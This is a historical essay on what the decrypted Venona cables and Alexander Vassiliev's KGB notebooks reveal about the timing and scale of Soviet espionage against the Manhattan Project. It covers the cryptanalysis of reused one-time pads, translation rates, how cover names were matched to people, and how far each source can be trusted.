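# What the Venona cables show about the timing and scale of Soviet atomic espionage

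## The decrypted cables and the KGB notebooks

Venona was an American codebreaking programme, which Britain joined by 1948, that decrypted part of the telegraph traffic between Moscow and Soviet intelligence officers abroad. It ran from 1943 to 1980, though almost all the messages date from the 1940s. Some of them concern the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. Two Soviet services spied on the project: the state security service, which changed names several times in those years and is best known by a later name, the KGB, and the GRU, the intelligence directorate of the Red Army's General Staff. The GRU had its own sources and ciphers. Officers at Moscow Center, the headquarters of KGB foreign intelligence, called both the bomb project and their effort to spy on it ENORMOZ ("enormous").

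The US government kept Venona secret until 1995. Historians have since used the cables to study when Moscow began to pursue the bomb in earnest and how many people inside the Manhattan Project gave it information. A second source became public in 2009, the notebooks of Alexander Vassiliev, a Russian journalist who had copied from KGB files. Both sources are incomplete. The cables include only messages exposed by a fault in how Soviet ciphers were made, and the notebooks contain only what Vassiliev had the time and permission to write down.

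### A codebook and a one-time pad

Soviet missions sent their telegrams over commercial circuits, so the US Army could obtain copies. Its stations intercepted them, and it also placed an officer inside the telegraph company RCA to photograph them, as Benson (1995) recounts in the first volume of a once-secret internal history. Reading the telegrams was harder than getting copies because a KGB clerk disguised each message twice.

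The clerk began with a codebook, which replaced each word or phrase with a number called a code group. The book that the KGB used in 1944 and 1945 held 10,000 groups; *The Venona Breakthrough*, a later chapter of the same NSA history, gives 0950 for "battleship" as an example. (The NSA, or National Security Agency, is the American signals-intelligence agency that inherited the programme.) The clerk then added a random number to each group. These numbers came from a one-time pad, a set of pages of random digits of which only the receiver had a copy. He added digit by digit without carrying, so 9 plus 2 gave 1. The receiving clerk subtracted the same digits and looked up the result in his own codebook.

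Nobody can break such a system if the clerks use each page only once. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the group 6134. It could stand for any of the 10,000 groups in the codebook, because each of them has one pad number that would turn it into 6134, and all pad numbers are equally likely.

A page that serves twice is a different case. Imagine that a KGB clerk in New York wants to send the words "battleship" and "sailed", while a clerk at the Soviet trade mission, which had a codebook of its own, wants to send "tractor" and "arrived". Neither knows that both their pads contain the same page. (Apart from 0950, the numbers here are invented.)

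| | KGB clerk | Trade clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Words | battleship, sailed | tractor, arrived |
| Code groups | 0950 3172 | 4426 5038 |
| Pad page | 6284 7719 | 6284 7719 |
| Telegram as sent | 6134 0881 | 0600 2747 |

An analyst who suspects the duplication subtracts the second telegram from the first, again without carrying or borrowing. 6134 minus 0600 therefore gives 6534, not the 5534 of ordinary subtraction, and 0881 minus 2747 gives 8144. This cancels the pad, so 6534 is exactly the difference between the code groups for "battleship" and "tractor". The analyst can use this difference to test guesses, though it does not identify either group by itself. If he has often met the group 4426 in trade telegrams, he tries it, adds it to 6534, and gets 0950. If 0950 also keeps turning up in other KGB messages, the guess was probably right. He then has the pad number as well, because 0600 minus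 4426 is 6284, but he still does not know what 0950 means.

The codebreakers called such a pair a "depth of two". The second telegram very often came from the trade mission, whose traffic about American war supplies was the largest in volume of all the Soviet systems. This traffic was of no intelligence interest in itself, but without it the codebreakers could not have read the KGB's messages.

The work began on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, with Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier. That October Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, found signs of reused pads in the trade traffic. In November 1944 Genevieve Feinstein worked out that Soviet clerks were including undisguised groups from the pad in their messages, so two messages with the same group in the right position had used the same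 pad page. NSA's *VENONA An Overview* gives a figure of about 35,000 duplicate pages. The reason the pad makers produced them remains uncertain, but Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suspects the pressure of war as German armies approached Moscow, and adds that the Soviets had distributed the duplicates so cleverly that none of their own users noticed.

These steps removed only the one-time pad encryption. Arlington Hall had no copy of the underlying codebook, so Meredith Gardner, a linguist who had taught German and Spanish, rebuilt it from the frequency and position of the code groups. By November 1946 the team had recovered about 200 of the 10,000 values, and within a few years it had more than 8,400. On 20 December 1946 Gardner decoded part of a New York telegram from 2 December 1944 and found the names of seventeen scientists "working on the problem", among them Hans Bethe, Niels Bohr and Enrico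 Fermi. The earlier part of the message could not be recovered, and Gardner could not tell who had listed the scientists for the KGB.

That codebook had come into use only in November or December 1943. Its predecessor was harder to break because its numbers did not follow alphabetical order, so solving one group did not help with its neighbours. Samuel Chew of the NSA broke into it in 1953 and 1954. His colleagues realised only then that a partly burned Soviet codebook, which an American team had taken from a castle in Saxony in 1945, was the same one. The Americans and British therefore read the messages of 1944 and 1945 first, mostly between 1947 and 1952, and read those of 1942 and 1943 after the major spy cases were over.

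### How much of the traffic became readable

Analysts could translate a message only if it had been collected, another collected message used the same pad page, and they could recover enough of the code groups to make sense of the text. In 1943, the KGB's New York station (an intelligence service's office abroad) sent Moscow an estimated 1,356 telegrams. The Americans copied 1,007 of them, and the analysts found matches for 479 and translated 205.

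Most writers take their figures from *The Venona Story*, a public brochure that Robert Louis Benson wrote for the NSA. It gives translation rates for New York from 1942 to 1944 and for Washington in 1945, but not for New York in 1945. The second volume of his internal NSA history, *Venona*, declassified later, gives that figure as 51 translations from 1,199 messages, or 4.2 per cent.

| KGB station, to Moscow | Messages sent | Translated, at least in part | Share |
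|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1939–1941 | more than 1,000 | 1 | about 0.1% or less |
| New York, 1942 | 1,277 (estimate) | 23 | 1.8% |
| New York, 1943 | 1,356 (estimate) | 205 | 15% |
| New York, 1944 | 860 | 418 | 49% |
| New York, 1945 | 1,199 | 51 | 4.2% |
| Washington, 1943–1944 | 427 | 0 | 0% |
| Washington, 1945 | 2,338 | 36 | 1.5% |
| San Francisco, 1943–1946 | no total given | 226 | "quite high" |

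The 697 translations cover about 15 per cent of the roughly 4,700 New York telegrams from 1942 to 1945, and three in five of the translated telegrams are from 1944. Any dating of Soviet interest from the cables has to allow for this partial and uneven coverage.

The readable messages are also clustered within each year, which the yearly rates don't show. Of the 205 from New York in 1943, 165 date from May, June and July, none from January, and one each from February, March and April. The 1944 yield is highest from May onward. Half of the 1945 translations are of messages from January. All the Washington messages date from two short periods, in March and June 1945.

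The codebreakers had less success with telegrams from Moscow to New York, which matters a good deal for atomic espionage because Moscow sent the instructions about what to collect. They translated 18 of these telegrams for 1942, four for 1943, two for 1944 and 68 for 1945, half of the 1945 total from March. Moscow's replies are therefore almost entirely missing for 1944, the year when New York's own reports are most legible.

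The overall percentage of messages read depends on which total is used. Peter Wright, a former officer of the British Security Service, wrote in his memoir *Spycatcher* that the codebreakers had read less than one per cent of the traffic. NSA calls this seriously misleading for the American stations. It plainly is for New York, though it is close to the truth for Washington. The total is also uncertain, because several Soviet offices in New York shared one series of message numbers, and one numbered transmission could contain several messages on unrelated subjects. For 1942, the codebreakers read 1.8 per cent of what the station sent, but 4.6 per cent of the 496 telegrams that the Americans had.

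The GRU is largely a blank. It may have been the more active of the two services in the United States before 1941: in 1940 its New York station sent an estimated 992 messages to the KGB's 335, and nobody has read any of them. From later years there are some fifty translations of New York GRU messages, from 1943, while hundreds remain unsolved. Of several thousand GRU messages from Washington between 1941 and 1945 the analysts solved about fifty, and those deal with routine business of the military attaché, such as open visits to defence factories. A separate Washington system, which presumably carried the espionage, never yielded at all. (Soviet naval intelligence, a third and junior service, is readable for 1943 and hardly otherwise.)

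London is the other large gap, and it matters because Britain had an atomic project before the Manhattan Project existed. The collection is missing almost all the KGB's traffic between London and Moscow. The few messages it does include are mostly telegrams from Moscow Center in September 1945; Benson cites a count of 15 London translations as of August 1958. The GRU's London messages are more numerous, about 260, but they date from 1940 to 1941 and from 1945 to 1947, with a gap during the years when the Americans were building the bomb.

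### What a readable cable leaves out

Cables described as "readable" can still have gaps, which the translators marked in two ways. "Unrecovered" meant that the analysts could in theory have obtained the text but had too little material to do it. "Unrecoverable" meant that the pad page used for the passage had no duplicate, so the text could never be decrypted.

A gap in a decrypted message could mislead analysts about its meaning. In 1948 Gardner had most of a New York telegram from 5 May 1944 but lacked its first twenty-four groups. He read the rest as a description of a KGB agent with the cover name ANTENNA. After analysts filled in the opening, the version reissued in June 1950 showed that ANTENNA was describing his friend Al Sarant, whom he recruited for the KGB.

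Most of what the spies stole never went by telegraph. A station collected far more paper than its cipher clerks could encode by hand, so it sent photographs of documents to Moscow by courier. In one telegram, the New York station reports that it has fifty-six rolls of film from the agent ROBERT and will send them by courier. An exception came in December 1944, when the station cabled a long, secret US Army table of post-war troop strengths row by row. But the cables are mostly about running agents (meetings, passwords, payments, recruitments, worries about surveillance), and they describe what an agent handed over in a line or two, if they mention it at all. The absence of technical detail in the cables is therefore weak evidence about what Moscow had.

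### From cover names to people

The cables use cover names for agents and for many other people and places. President Roosevelt was KAPITAN, San Francisco was BABYLON and the State Department was THE BANK. A cover name alone does not show that someone was a spy, because many public figures who had nothing to do with espionage had one.

Analysts could identify a source most easily when the cables gave both the real name and the cover name. This is how the codebreakers identified Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb. One telegram gives his real name, which they could compare with the cover name MLAD in later ones. According to OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a US Department of Energy account, the cover name itself would have been a clue, since MLAD means "youngster" and Hall was 19 when he began to spy.

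More often a message gave only a detail to follow up. One gave the real first name of LIBERAL's wife, Ethel. Gardner learned from a telegram of September 1944 that LIBERAL was the new cover name for ANTENNA. In 1950 the FBI finally identified him as Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group of engineers for the KGB and whose brother-in-law, David Greenglass, worked at Los Alamos. From 1948 on, the FBI did most of this matching, comparing its files with the movements, jobs and family circumstances mentioned in the messages. In the summer of 1949 it identified REST and CHARLES, two successive cover names for one source, as Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked in the British team at Los Alamos. Where a cable quoted a government document, investigators could also look for the original and ask who had handled it.

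The method worked best on people who came up often. Most of the unidentified cover names in the New York traffic occur three times or fewer, and so few mentions in fragmentary text may give an investigator nothing to check. According to the count that Benson reproduces, by August 1958 the analysts and the FBI had identified 222 cover names, including those of intelligence officers, out of 653 in the KGB traffic between Moscow and its American stations. In the small set of messages from Moscow to London, 5 of 22 had been identified. Some identifications came later, but most of the names remain unidentified.

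The translations are also easy to misread. The KGB changed cover names and sometimes reassigned old ones to different people. The analysts seldom corrected earlier footnotes when they learned more, so the same person may be "unidentified" in one translation and named in another. On a telegram from October 1944, a typed footnote identifies BUMBLE-BEE as the atomic spy David Greenglass, but someone has changed this by hand to Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist. NSA accepts the handwritten correction.

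### The release of July 1995

The US government began opening the archive in July 1995 by releasing forty-nine translations that NSA had identified as relating to atomic espionage. Forty-seven were of KGB messages, one was of a GRU message and one was of a Soviet diplomatic message. Five more releases followed, and the public total is now about 3,000 translations, with only the last and best version of each included.

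The forty-nine messages show parts of the activities of Fuchs, Hall, the Rosenbergs, David Greenglass and his wife Ruth, and the courier Harry Gold. Leonid Kvasnikov, cover name ANTON, oversaw the New York side of this work and was the KGB officer in charge of atomic espionage in the United States. He and the Rosenberg group also dealt with jet aircraft, radar and rockets, so much of what the atomic messages contain is the ordinary business of handling agents. The set also includes cover names that nobody could confidently match to a person. NSA singles out PERS as important and still unidentified, and describes the role of VEKSEL as "uncertain but troubling".

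The forty-nine are only a selection of the cables on the subject, which the agency chose using what it knew in 1995 about which names belonged to atomic work. The later releases, which NSA arranged by station, also include a GRU message from London in August 1941 about Fuchs, a Moscow telegram of September 1945 praising the atomic information of an agent called TINA, and an apparent reference to the subject from San Francisco in November 1945. The sixth release contained more complete versions of some of the original forty-nine, with names that the agency had withheld for privacy, including that of Rose Olson, a woman in Chicago whose cover name was FLOX.

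### Vassiliev's notebooks

The second body of evidence exists because of a book contract. In the early 1990s the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service and one of the KGB's successors, agreed to help the American publisher Crown with a series of books, each pairing a current or former KGB officer with a Western author. Alexander Vassiliev, who had left the KGB in 1990 to become a journalist, worked with the American historian Allen Weinstein on a book about KGB operations in the United States.

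Haynes and Klehr (2009), in *Alexander Vassiliev's Notebooks*, describe how Vassiliev worked in the SVR's archive from early 1994 to early 1996. He could not photocopy the files, but he could take unrestricted handwritten notes for his own use and copy whole passages word for word. For Weinstein he wrote summaries, most of them without sources' real names, which a committee of senior SVR officers checked before release. The censorship applied only to these summaries, which is why the notebooks contain so much more than *The Haunted Wood*, the book that Weinstein and Vassiliev published in 1999.

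By then the arrangement had collapsed. Crown cancelled the contract in 1995, the SVR lost enthusiasm, and Vassiliev received threats from communist officers in the service when a communist victory in the 1996 presidential election looked likely. He moved to London in 1996. Fearing a search at the airport, he took only the summaries, on computer disks, and left the notebooks with friends, who sent them to him by courier in 2001. John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, two American historians of Soviet espionage, learned of the notebooks in 2005, had them translated, and wrote *Spies* (2009) with Vassiliev. Vassiliev gave the originals to the Library of Congress the same year.

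The eight notebooks and a set of loose pages total 1,115 pages. They contain extracts, quotations and summaries from several thousand KGB documents, with references to the file and page of each. Anyone can read them as scans of the handwriting, as typed Russian text or in English, all with the same page numbers. The Wilson Center's *Venona Project and Vassiliev Notebooks Index and Concordance* covers both the notebooks and the American cables, so a reader can trace a cover name through both. This is helpful because the NSA put its cables online as more than 5,000 pages of unsearchable images.

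He saw many operational files of the KGB stations in America and some personal files on officers and sources, but far from all of them, and no GRU files. He saw only the first volume of the ENORMOZ file, which runs to the end of 1945. The notebooks therefore lack anything the later volumes say about atomic sources after that date, or about what Moscow came to think of the earlier ones, except where another file he saw mentioned it.

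Within those limits, the notebooks fill gaps in the cables. Vassiliev's access to documents did not depend on duplicate pad pages, so his notes can cover 1942 and early 1943, which were closed to the codebreakers. Some of the decrypted cables also appear in his notes, which give in plain text the passages that Arlington Hall never recovered. Haynes and Klehr regard this overlap as one of the main reasons to believe that the notes are genuine, though nobody outside the Russian service can compare them with the original files.

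## How far the two sources can be trusted

Readers of the notebooks have to trust Vassiliev's copying, and most readers of the cables have to trust the NSA's translators, because the agency published the messages in English. Critics have attacked both sources. Some doubt that the documents are real, some doubt that the footnotes match the cover names to the right people, and some doubt that KGB officers told Moscow the truth. These doubts need separate answers, because a genuine telegram can have a wrong footnote, and a correctly identified officer can still have lied to Moscow.

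### The critics

Much of the criticism comes from defenders of Alger Hiss, a State Department official convicted of perjury after denying that he had spied for the Soviet Union. Hiss had nothing to do with the bomb, but the same analysts worked on both the cable about him and the atomic cables.

That cable, no. 1822 from Washington on 30 March 1945, describes a spy with the cover name ALES, whom the NSA calls "probably Alger Hiss". John Lowenthal, an American lawyer and filmmaker, replied that the cable does not confirm Hiss's guilt, because the FBI had matched him to ALES only tentatively. *The Venona Cables*, an overview on a website about the Hiss case, claims that the FBI eventually dropped the match. Lowenthal disputes the identification of ALES as Hiss, so his objection would apply even if the telegram were entirely genuine.

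The translators also had to infer part of what they printed. Wilson Center's *Venona New York KGB 1944*, a retyped collection of the translations, includes a telegram of 6 November 1944 in which one code group could mean that "I", "he", "we" or "they" had decided to hand over some agents. The translators chose "I" and listed the alternatives in a note, as they usually did. They also put brackets around words they had supplied and a letter before doubtful readings, so a careful reader can see most of the guesses. Some errors were plain mistakes. *Retranslating Venona 1822* compares the Russian text of the ALES cable, which came out in 2005, with the English version of the 1990s. The Russian refers to an earlier telegram as no. 28, which the English gives as no. 283.

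The main complaint about the notebooks is that Vassiliev took notes badly. *Alexander Vassiliev*, a page on the same website, describes them as an important but somewhat unreliable resource. It says he was an untrained researcher who copied whatever interested him and often took down only an extract or a summary. It also reports mistranslations in the English version. Its most specific charge comes from the Russian historian Svetlana Chervonnaya, who studied Vitaly Pavlov's "Orientation", a document of April 1942. She concluded that Vassiliev's notes had distorted its meaning and that historians had repeated the distortion.

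A sceptic can add that the Russian intelligence service chose which files Vassiliev saw. Haynes and Klehr acknowledge that it did not show him everything and that it backed the book project partly to get good press.

Vassiliev sued one critic, Lowenthal, for libel in England. Lowenthal had written that Vassiliev, if he was honest, would say he had never come across Hiss's name in connection with work for the Soviet special services. Vassiliev lost in 2003, when the jury found that this was "fair comment". The verdict protected Lowenthal's statement as an opinion and did not establish that Vassiliev's notes are false.

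Some admirers of the journalist I. F. Stone doubted that the notebooks were authentic after they described him as a Soviet agent from 1936 to 1938. According to History News Network's *Historians' Muted Response to the Vassiliev Papers Is Surprising*, which defends the notebooks, several other reviewers conceded that historians had been wrong to ridicule the idea of widespread Soviet spying, but argued that most of the stolen information did not matter. Amy Knight, a historian of the Soviet security services, made a related argument in the *Times Literary Supplement* in 2009, saying that Stalin's regime could not use even good intelligence to make rational decisions. Neither argument gives a reason to think that the notes are forged.

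### Cables and notes side by side

Haynes and Klehr wrote *Spies* with Vassiliev, so they have an interest in his notebooks being trusted. They argue that the notes agree with evidence from archives that were still closed when he worked in Moscow. In 2006 a group of historians, archivists and intelligence professionals spent a day in Washington examining the notebooks and questioning him, and all judged them genuine. Haynes and Klehr admit that he miscopied some words, sometimes forgot to mark where a quotation ended, and could not always explain his own cryptic summaries.

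They also claim that cables translated by Venona appear in the notes with their "undeciphered portions in plain text", a claim outsiders can test. Two telegrams about Klaus Fuchs allow a fair test, since Vassiliev has an entry for each under the same date. When they were sent, Fuchs's cover name was CHARLES and his courier Harry Gold's was ARNO. On 27 February 1945 Moscow Center sent New York a series of questions about Fuchs in cable 183, which is reproduced in the Wilson Center's *Venona New York KGB 1945*.

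| Cable 183 in the American translation | Vassiliev's entry for 27 February 1945 |
|---|---|
| Where and in what capacity CHARLES works at the PRESERVE (Los Alamos) | Where exactly he works at Preserve and what he does |
| The object of his trip to Chicago and whom he met | Why he went to Chicago and whom he saw |
| What he has been doing since August | The same |
| Why the meeting is "only in June" (a doubtful reading) | Why the date is so far off, in June |
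| More questions about ARNO, the sister, the meeting and the materials; 12 code groups missing | "etc." |
| A new cover name, ANT, for CHARLES's sister | Nothing |
| A second item, with 88 groups missing | Nothing |

The first four questions appear in the same order and nearly the same words in both texts, and Vassiliev's note confirms the doubtful reading about June. But the note fills none of the gaps in the American text. Vassiliev wrote "etc." just where that text becomes fragmentary. A suspicious reader could infer that he was paraphrasing the published translation, but a copyist who already had the gist might also have stopped there.

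The result is similar for New York's cable 1606 of 16 November 1944. The station reports that ARNO has visited CHARLES's sister and learned that CHARLES is at "camp no. 2", another name for Los Alamos, and did not go back to Britain as the station had assumed. He had telephoned her from Chicago and promised to come at Christmas. Vassiliev's summary includes all of this and adds that CHARLES was in Chicago on business, but it omits that he told his sister which state the camp was in. The American text breaks off as the station starts to explain its mistake, with forty groups unrecoverable, and Vassiliev does not give the explanation either. Haynes and Klehr's claim therefore fails for both Fuchs telegrams.

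Vassiliev's notes improve slightly on the American translation of the November 1944 telegram in which New York introduced Theodore Hall. The translation says that BEK, the journalist Sergei Kurnakov, met Hall's friend Saville Sax, but then has a garbled group and the meaningless words "our automobile". In Vassiliev's version, Kurnakov met Sax, "of whom he speaks highly". The notes also supply the signature missing from the American copy, ANTON, who was the station's atomic specialist, Leonid Kvasnikov. Both improvements are small, and a reader could have guessed the signature.

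Such agreement proves less if Vassiliev could have seen the American versions before he took his notes. The NSA released its first forty-nine atomic translations in July 1995, while he was still working in the archive. The Hall telegram was probably among them, so for that telegram only the passages that the Americans could not read count as independent support.

The Fuchs telegrams came out later. NSA's *VENONA Historical Monograph #3* lists both in the third release, and The Black Vault's *The VENONA Documents, February 1945*, an index of the cables, places Moscow's questions in the same batch. In the autumn of 1995 William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, expected this release in early 1996. An internal NSA memo shows that the eleven messages in it that touched on British affairs were cleared only on 12 December. Vassiliev's access ended in early 1996. If he made these notes when he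 says he did, he almost certainly had not seen the American text.

Haynes and Klehr first saw the notebooks in 2005, when the cables were already public, so the release dates alone cannot rule out that someone wrote or altered the entries later. Better evidence comes from material in the notes that is missing from the American releases.

Cable 183 is a reply to New York's telegram no. 169, which the codebreakers never had. Vassiliev's notes include a New York telegram of 23 February, four days before cable 183, which is presumably no. 169. In it Kvasnikov reports that ARNO has met CHARLES at his sister's home, that their next meeting will be on the first Sunday in June, and that CHARLES has turned down 1,000 dollars. Moscow's questions make sense as a reaction to this, especially the one about June. According to New York's answer of 2 March, also in the notes, CHARLES himself had asked for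 June because he wanted as few meetings as possible near Los Alamos and would by then have results from preparing the bomb for its test.

The sister's cover name is a smaller piece of evidence against forgery. Vassiliev did not copy the instruction in cable 183 to call her ANT. He refers to her only as CHARLES's sister in his entries for 16 November and 23 February, but as ANT in New York's answer of 2 March. A forger working from the published cable could have done this, but he would have had to leave out the instruction and still use the name in the later entry.

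The agreement between the cables and Vassiliev's notes supports the cables too. Crowell, who had supervised the last stages of Venona, vouched for the translations as "authentic material" in 1996, but the NSA would be expected to do that. Vassiliev's notes come from the service that sent and received the telegrams. Two rival services are unlikely to have produced forgeries that fit together this well, so both sets of documents are almost certainly real. However, the notes are a less complete copy than Haynes and Klehr suggest, so an item's absence from them is poor evidence that the KGB file lacked it.

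### Whether the names are right

The footnotes to the cables are less reliable than the text. The cover name MAJ appears in telegrams 1585 and 1586, both sent from New York on 12 November 1944. The footnotes identify him as Stepan Apresyan, the station chief, in one and as Pavel Fedosimov in the other. Two days later the station reported that Julius Rosenberg had recruited HUGHES, a good friend of METER. The analysts thought each was probably either Joel Barr or Alfred Sarant, but could not say which was which. Citing such a footnote without the "probably" overstates what the analysts concluded.

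The notebooks help because KGB officers often used real names when they first reported on someone. Vassiliev's notes include Moscow's reply about Hall, also dated 16 November, in which the Center calls Hall MLAD and Sax STAR. In Hall's case, the notes therefore show the KGB itself making the identification that the codebreakers had deduced by comparing telegrams.

Where a name appears on the notebook page matters, because Vassiliev used the right-hand margin for topics, comments and reminders to himself. The margin note beside an entry from late 1941 about a source called LISZT reads "Cairncross", meaning the British official John Cairncross, while the entry's text gives only the cover name. Vassiliev may well have known from another file that LISZT was Cairncross, but the entry does not prove it.

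Correctly identifying the person behind a cover name does not prove that the person was a spy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of Los Alamos, had the cover name CHESTER and later YEW. In January 1943 Moscow wrote that the GRU had been trying to win him over since June 1942 and that his recruitment did not seem possible. A year later a KGB report still listed him as someone to pursue. The *History News Network* article concludes that the notebooks clear him of treason. They at least show that he could appear in the file under a cover name without being a source.

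The notebooks can also reopen old disputes over identity, as they did with ALES. In a talk at an NSA symposium, *"Ales" is Still Hiss*, Haynes and Klehr (2007) defended the identification of ALES as Alger Hiss by comparing cable 1822 with a telegram of 5 March 1945 that Vassiliev had copied. *New "ALES" Cable* notes that ALES appears only once in the decrypted cables, so each new document matters a lot. The identification of CHARLES as Fuchs rests on much broader evidence, and one mistaken footnote would not overturn it. The cables and notes place CHARLES at Los Alamos and in the theoretical group of Rudolf Peierls, another physicist from the British mission. They also record that Gold visited his sister, and that he arrived from Britain late in 1943 after two years of work for the GRU.

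### What officers told Moscow

An officer abroad had reasons to make his sources sound important, and in one case the notes let us compare what an agent wrote with what reached Moscow. In March 1942 an agent with the cover name CHAP talked to Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University in New York, about a "radio-active bomb", and wrote a report in English. Four days later the New York station telegraphed the news to Moscow.

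CHAP had written that the Columbia laboratory was far enough along to be "planning on trying it out" in a desert, and that the bomb "has not been perfected". He had also written that the Germans "may be advanced sufficiently" to use such a weapon. The summary of the telegram omits these doubts. In it, the scientists are "ready to test the bomb" and the Germans can already use such a weapon. Either the officer in New York or whoever summarised his telegram in Moscow could have made the change. The Center replied on 5 April that the Americans were indeed doing major work on uranium-235, but that the report exaggerated what they had achieved.

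Moscow could make such judgments because it had more than one channel. When someone left a secret document about the bomb project at the Soviet consulate in New York in 1944, the Center found that other sources corroborated it. The Center told the New York station to identify the visitor. It also called the "nonchalance, or indifference" with which the station had reported it "quite shocking". Officers also reported on one another. According to NSA, one of Apresyan's colleagues complained to Moscow that he was young, inexperienced and had never served abroad.

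The stations reported failures as well. In March 1945 New York admitted that it had tried for six months to get someone to Hiskey, and had spent 200 dollars on a trip, without result. The work in America was "going badly" and most information about the American project came from London, according to an action plan that Pavel Fitin, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, approved in November 1944. These admissions are a reason to doubt that the Russian service picked this file to impress Western readers.

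Even an unfavourable report could be self-serving. In a memorandum dated 11 August 1943, Fitin called the results of atomic espionage unsatisfactory and complained that the KGB and GRU were pursuing the same scientists. He ended by asking for the GRU's atomic agents. His account of the rivalry may be accurate, but it was also an argument for giving him more control.

The most reliable reports are those of papers being delivered. In March 1944 the New York station told Moscow that Fuchs had handed over fifty pages, and that July the Center complained about spelling mistakes in the typed copies of his material. An officer could hardly have invented fifty pages of physics for Soviet specialists to read. Claims about what a person was willing to do are less reliable, because they often passed through several people. In December 1944 the station's evidence that David Greenglass would help came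 from his wife Ruth, who had just visited him, and from his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg, who was "firmly convinced" that Greenglass would be glad to meet a Soviet officer.

Lists of agents need the same care. In February 1944 two KGB officers named four people in a report on the atomic work: Fuchs, CHAP, a source in Britain called ERIC, and another in America called FOGEL. The officers also wrote that American intelligence was watching CHAP, so he could not question Hiskey about the bomb, and that FOGEL did not know the KGB was using him.

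## New York in 1944: how readability shapes the apparent timing

Part of the apparent rise in Soviet atomic spying in 1944 must come from the codebreakers' success with that year's New York telegrams. They read about half of them, a larger share than for any other year. A historian who had only the decrypted cables would probably date serious spying on the American bomb project to 1944, because decrypted telegrams about the bomb are rare before then. In February 1944 the New York station reported a meeting with Klaus Fuchs, by the end of the year it had two more sources at Los Alamos, and in April 1945 Moscow praised the results.

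### Three sources in ten months

Fuchs came first, reaching the United States in late 1943, according to background notes by the American television series NOVA. He joined a team based at Columbia University that was looking for ways to separate uranium-235, which is better suited to a bomb, from the heavier uranium-238. Harry Gold met him on 5 February 1944, and four days later the New York station telegraphed Moscow an account that referred to Fuchs as REST, his cover name at the time. Much of the text is missing, but the surviving part describes the work as the separation of uranium isotopes. On 15 June the station reported receiving part of a technical paper from him, numbered MSN-12. The British National Archives hold the whole paper, so historians can check what he gave away, which is rarely possible with the cables. By November he was at Los Alamos and appeared in the telegrams as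 CHARLES.

The approach to David Greenglass began with a search for a safe flat. On 21 September 1944, New York told Moscow that Julius Rosenberg and his wife recommended Ruth Greenglass, a 21-year-old member of the Young Communist League, for this purpose. In the telegram, which NSA's internal history quotes, the station added that the army had called up her husband, David, and that he was now working at the ENORMOZ plant at Santa Fe, meaning Los Alamos. It also asked permission to use a Communist Party contact to find people working on ENORMOZ. On 14 November it reported that Ruth had agreed to help draw her husband in. She would leave for New Mexico on 22 November, David would have a week's leave, and Rosenberg would brief her twice before she went.

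Two days before that second telegram, New York had introduced Theodore Hall to Moscow. The telegram of 12 November, which the Wilson Center hosts in a retyped copy, describes him as a talented 19-year-old physicist with a Harvard degree. On the advice of his friend Saville Sax, Hall had given Sergei Kurnakov, the journalist who worked for the KGB, a report on Los Alamos and the names of its leading people. He was due back at the laboratory within days, so the officers in New York arranged to stay in touch with him without waiting for Moscow. The names of the seventeen scientists in the telegram of 2 December 1944, which Meredith Gardner broke into two years later, may well come from Hall's report too.

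Moscow Center assessed Fuchs's information in a telegram to New York of 10 April 1945, which the analysts recovered only in part. NSA quotes Moscow as saying that his information on the bomb "is of great value". His latest report contained "information received for the first time from you" about the electromagnetic method of separating uranium. The words "from you" mean that New York had not sent such information before, but Moscow may already have had it from London.

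### Counting the forty-nine

The obvious way to quantify this pattern is to count the forty-nine atomic translations that NSA released in July 1995, all but two of which are KGB messages. NSA's list of the 1944 documents includes some of the forty-nine from February and from every month from May through December, but none from January, March or April. The Black Vault summarizes each message in one line, and its lists for six of the months include nineteen of the forty-nine.

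| Month | Messages from the first release | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| August 1943 | 2 | Information on ENORMOZ from a source called QUANTUM; an agent in the Canadian parliament |
| February 1944 | 2 | The meeting with Fuchs; a mostly unrecovered report |
| September 1944 | 6 | New cover names; a payment to an aviation engineer; robot aircraft; a status report; recruitment by the Rosenbergs; President Roosevelt's activities |
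| October 1944 | 2 | New cover names; partly garbled information on new sources |
| December 1944 | 5 | The list of scientists; status reports on agents; a garbled request for caution; information from Los Alamos; a new laboratory |
| November 1945 | 2 | The Oppenheimers and the bomb project; Professor Smyth's publication on atomic energy |

The other thirty cables in NSA's list are spread over the remaining months of 1944 and the rest of 1943 and 1945. One, from 21 March 1945, is about a visit to Chicago by someone with the cover name HURON.

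Most of the messages came from the New York station. Four of the six September messages match telegrams in NSA's internal history, and New York sent all four to Moscow. The KGB's Washington station cannot have contributed any for 1944, because nobody has read any of its messages from that year. For August 1943, NSA counts five translations of New York KGB telegrams, and The Black Vault's list has five that fit, the one about QUANTUM and four from the second release. The Canadian message must then have had another sender. It could be the single GRU message, although the summary calls the man a KGB agent.

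The set is a poor measure of interest in the bomb, because some of its messages concern other things. The September payment was 500 dollars for William Perl, an engineer at the government's aeronautics research agency, and the robot aircraft were an American copy of the German V-1 flying bomb. Several telegrams about Fuchs are also missing from the set. The Black Vault places an October 1944 telegram about his sister in the third release, with two about his whereabouts from November 1944 and February 1945. NSA discusses Moscow's praise of April 1945 together with the two about his whereabouts, so that telegram was probably released with them. If so, a count of the forty-nine leaves out the cables' clearest statement of Fuchs's value to Moscow.

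### Dividing by the share that was readable

A simple correction is to divide the number of atomic telegrams read by the share of all telegrams that the analysts could read. The four months of 1944 in the table contain fifteen messages. At that year's rate of 49 per cent, New York would have sent about 31, or eight a month. The single New York telegram from August 1943, at that year's rate of 15 per cent, represents about seven. The correction raises the monthly figure from nearly four to about eight for 1944 and from one to about seven for August 1943, which removes most of the difference between them.

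However, one telegram is too few for a reliable estimate. If New York had sent thirty atomic telegrams that August, the chance of the analysts reading no more than one would still have been almost 5 per cent. If they had read none, the correction would have given an estimate of zero, whatever the rate.

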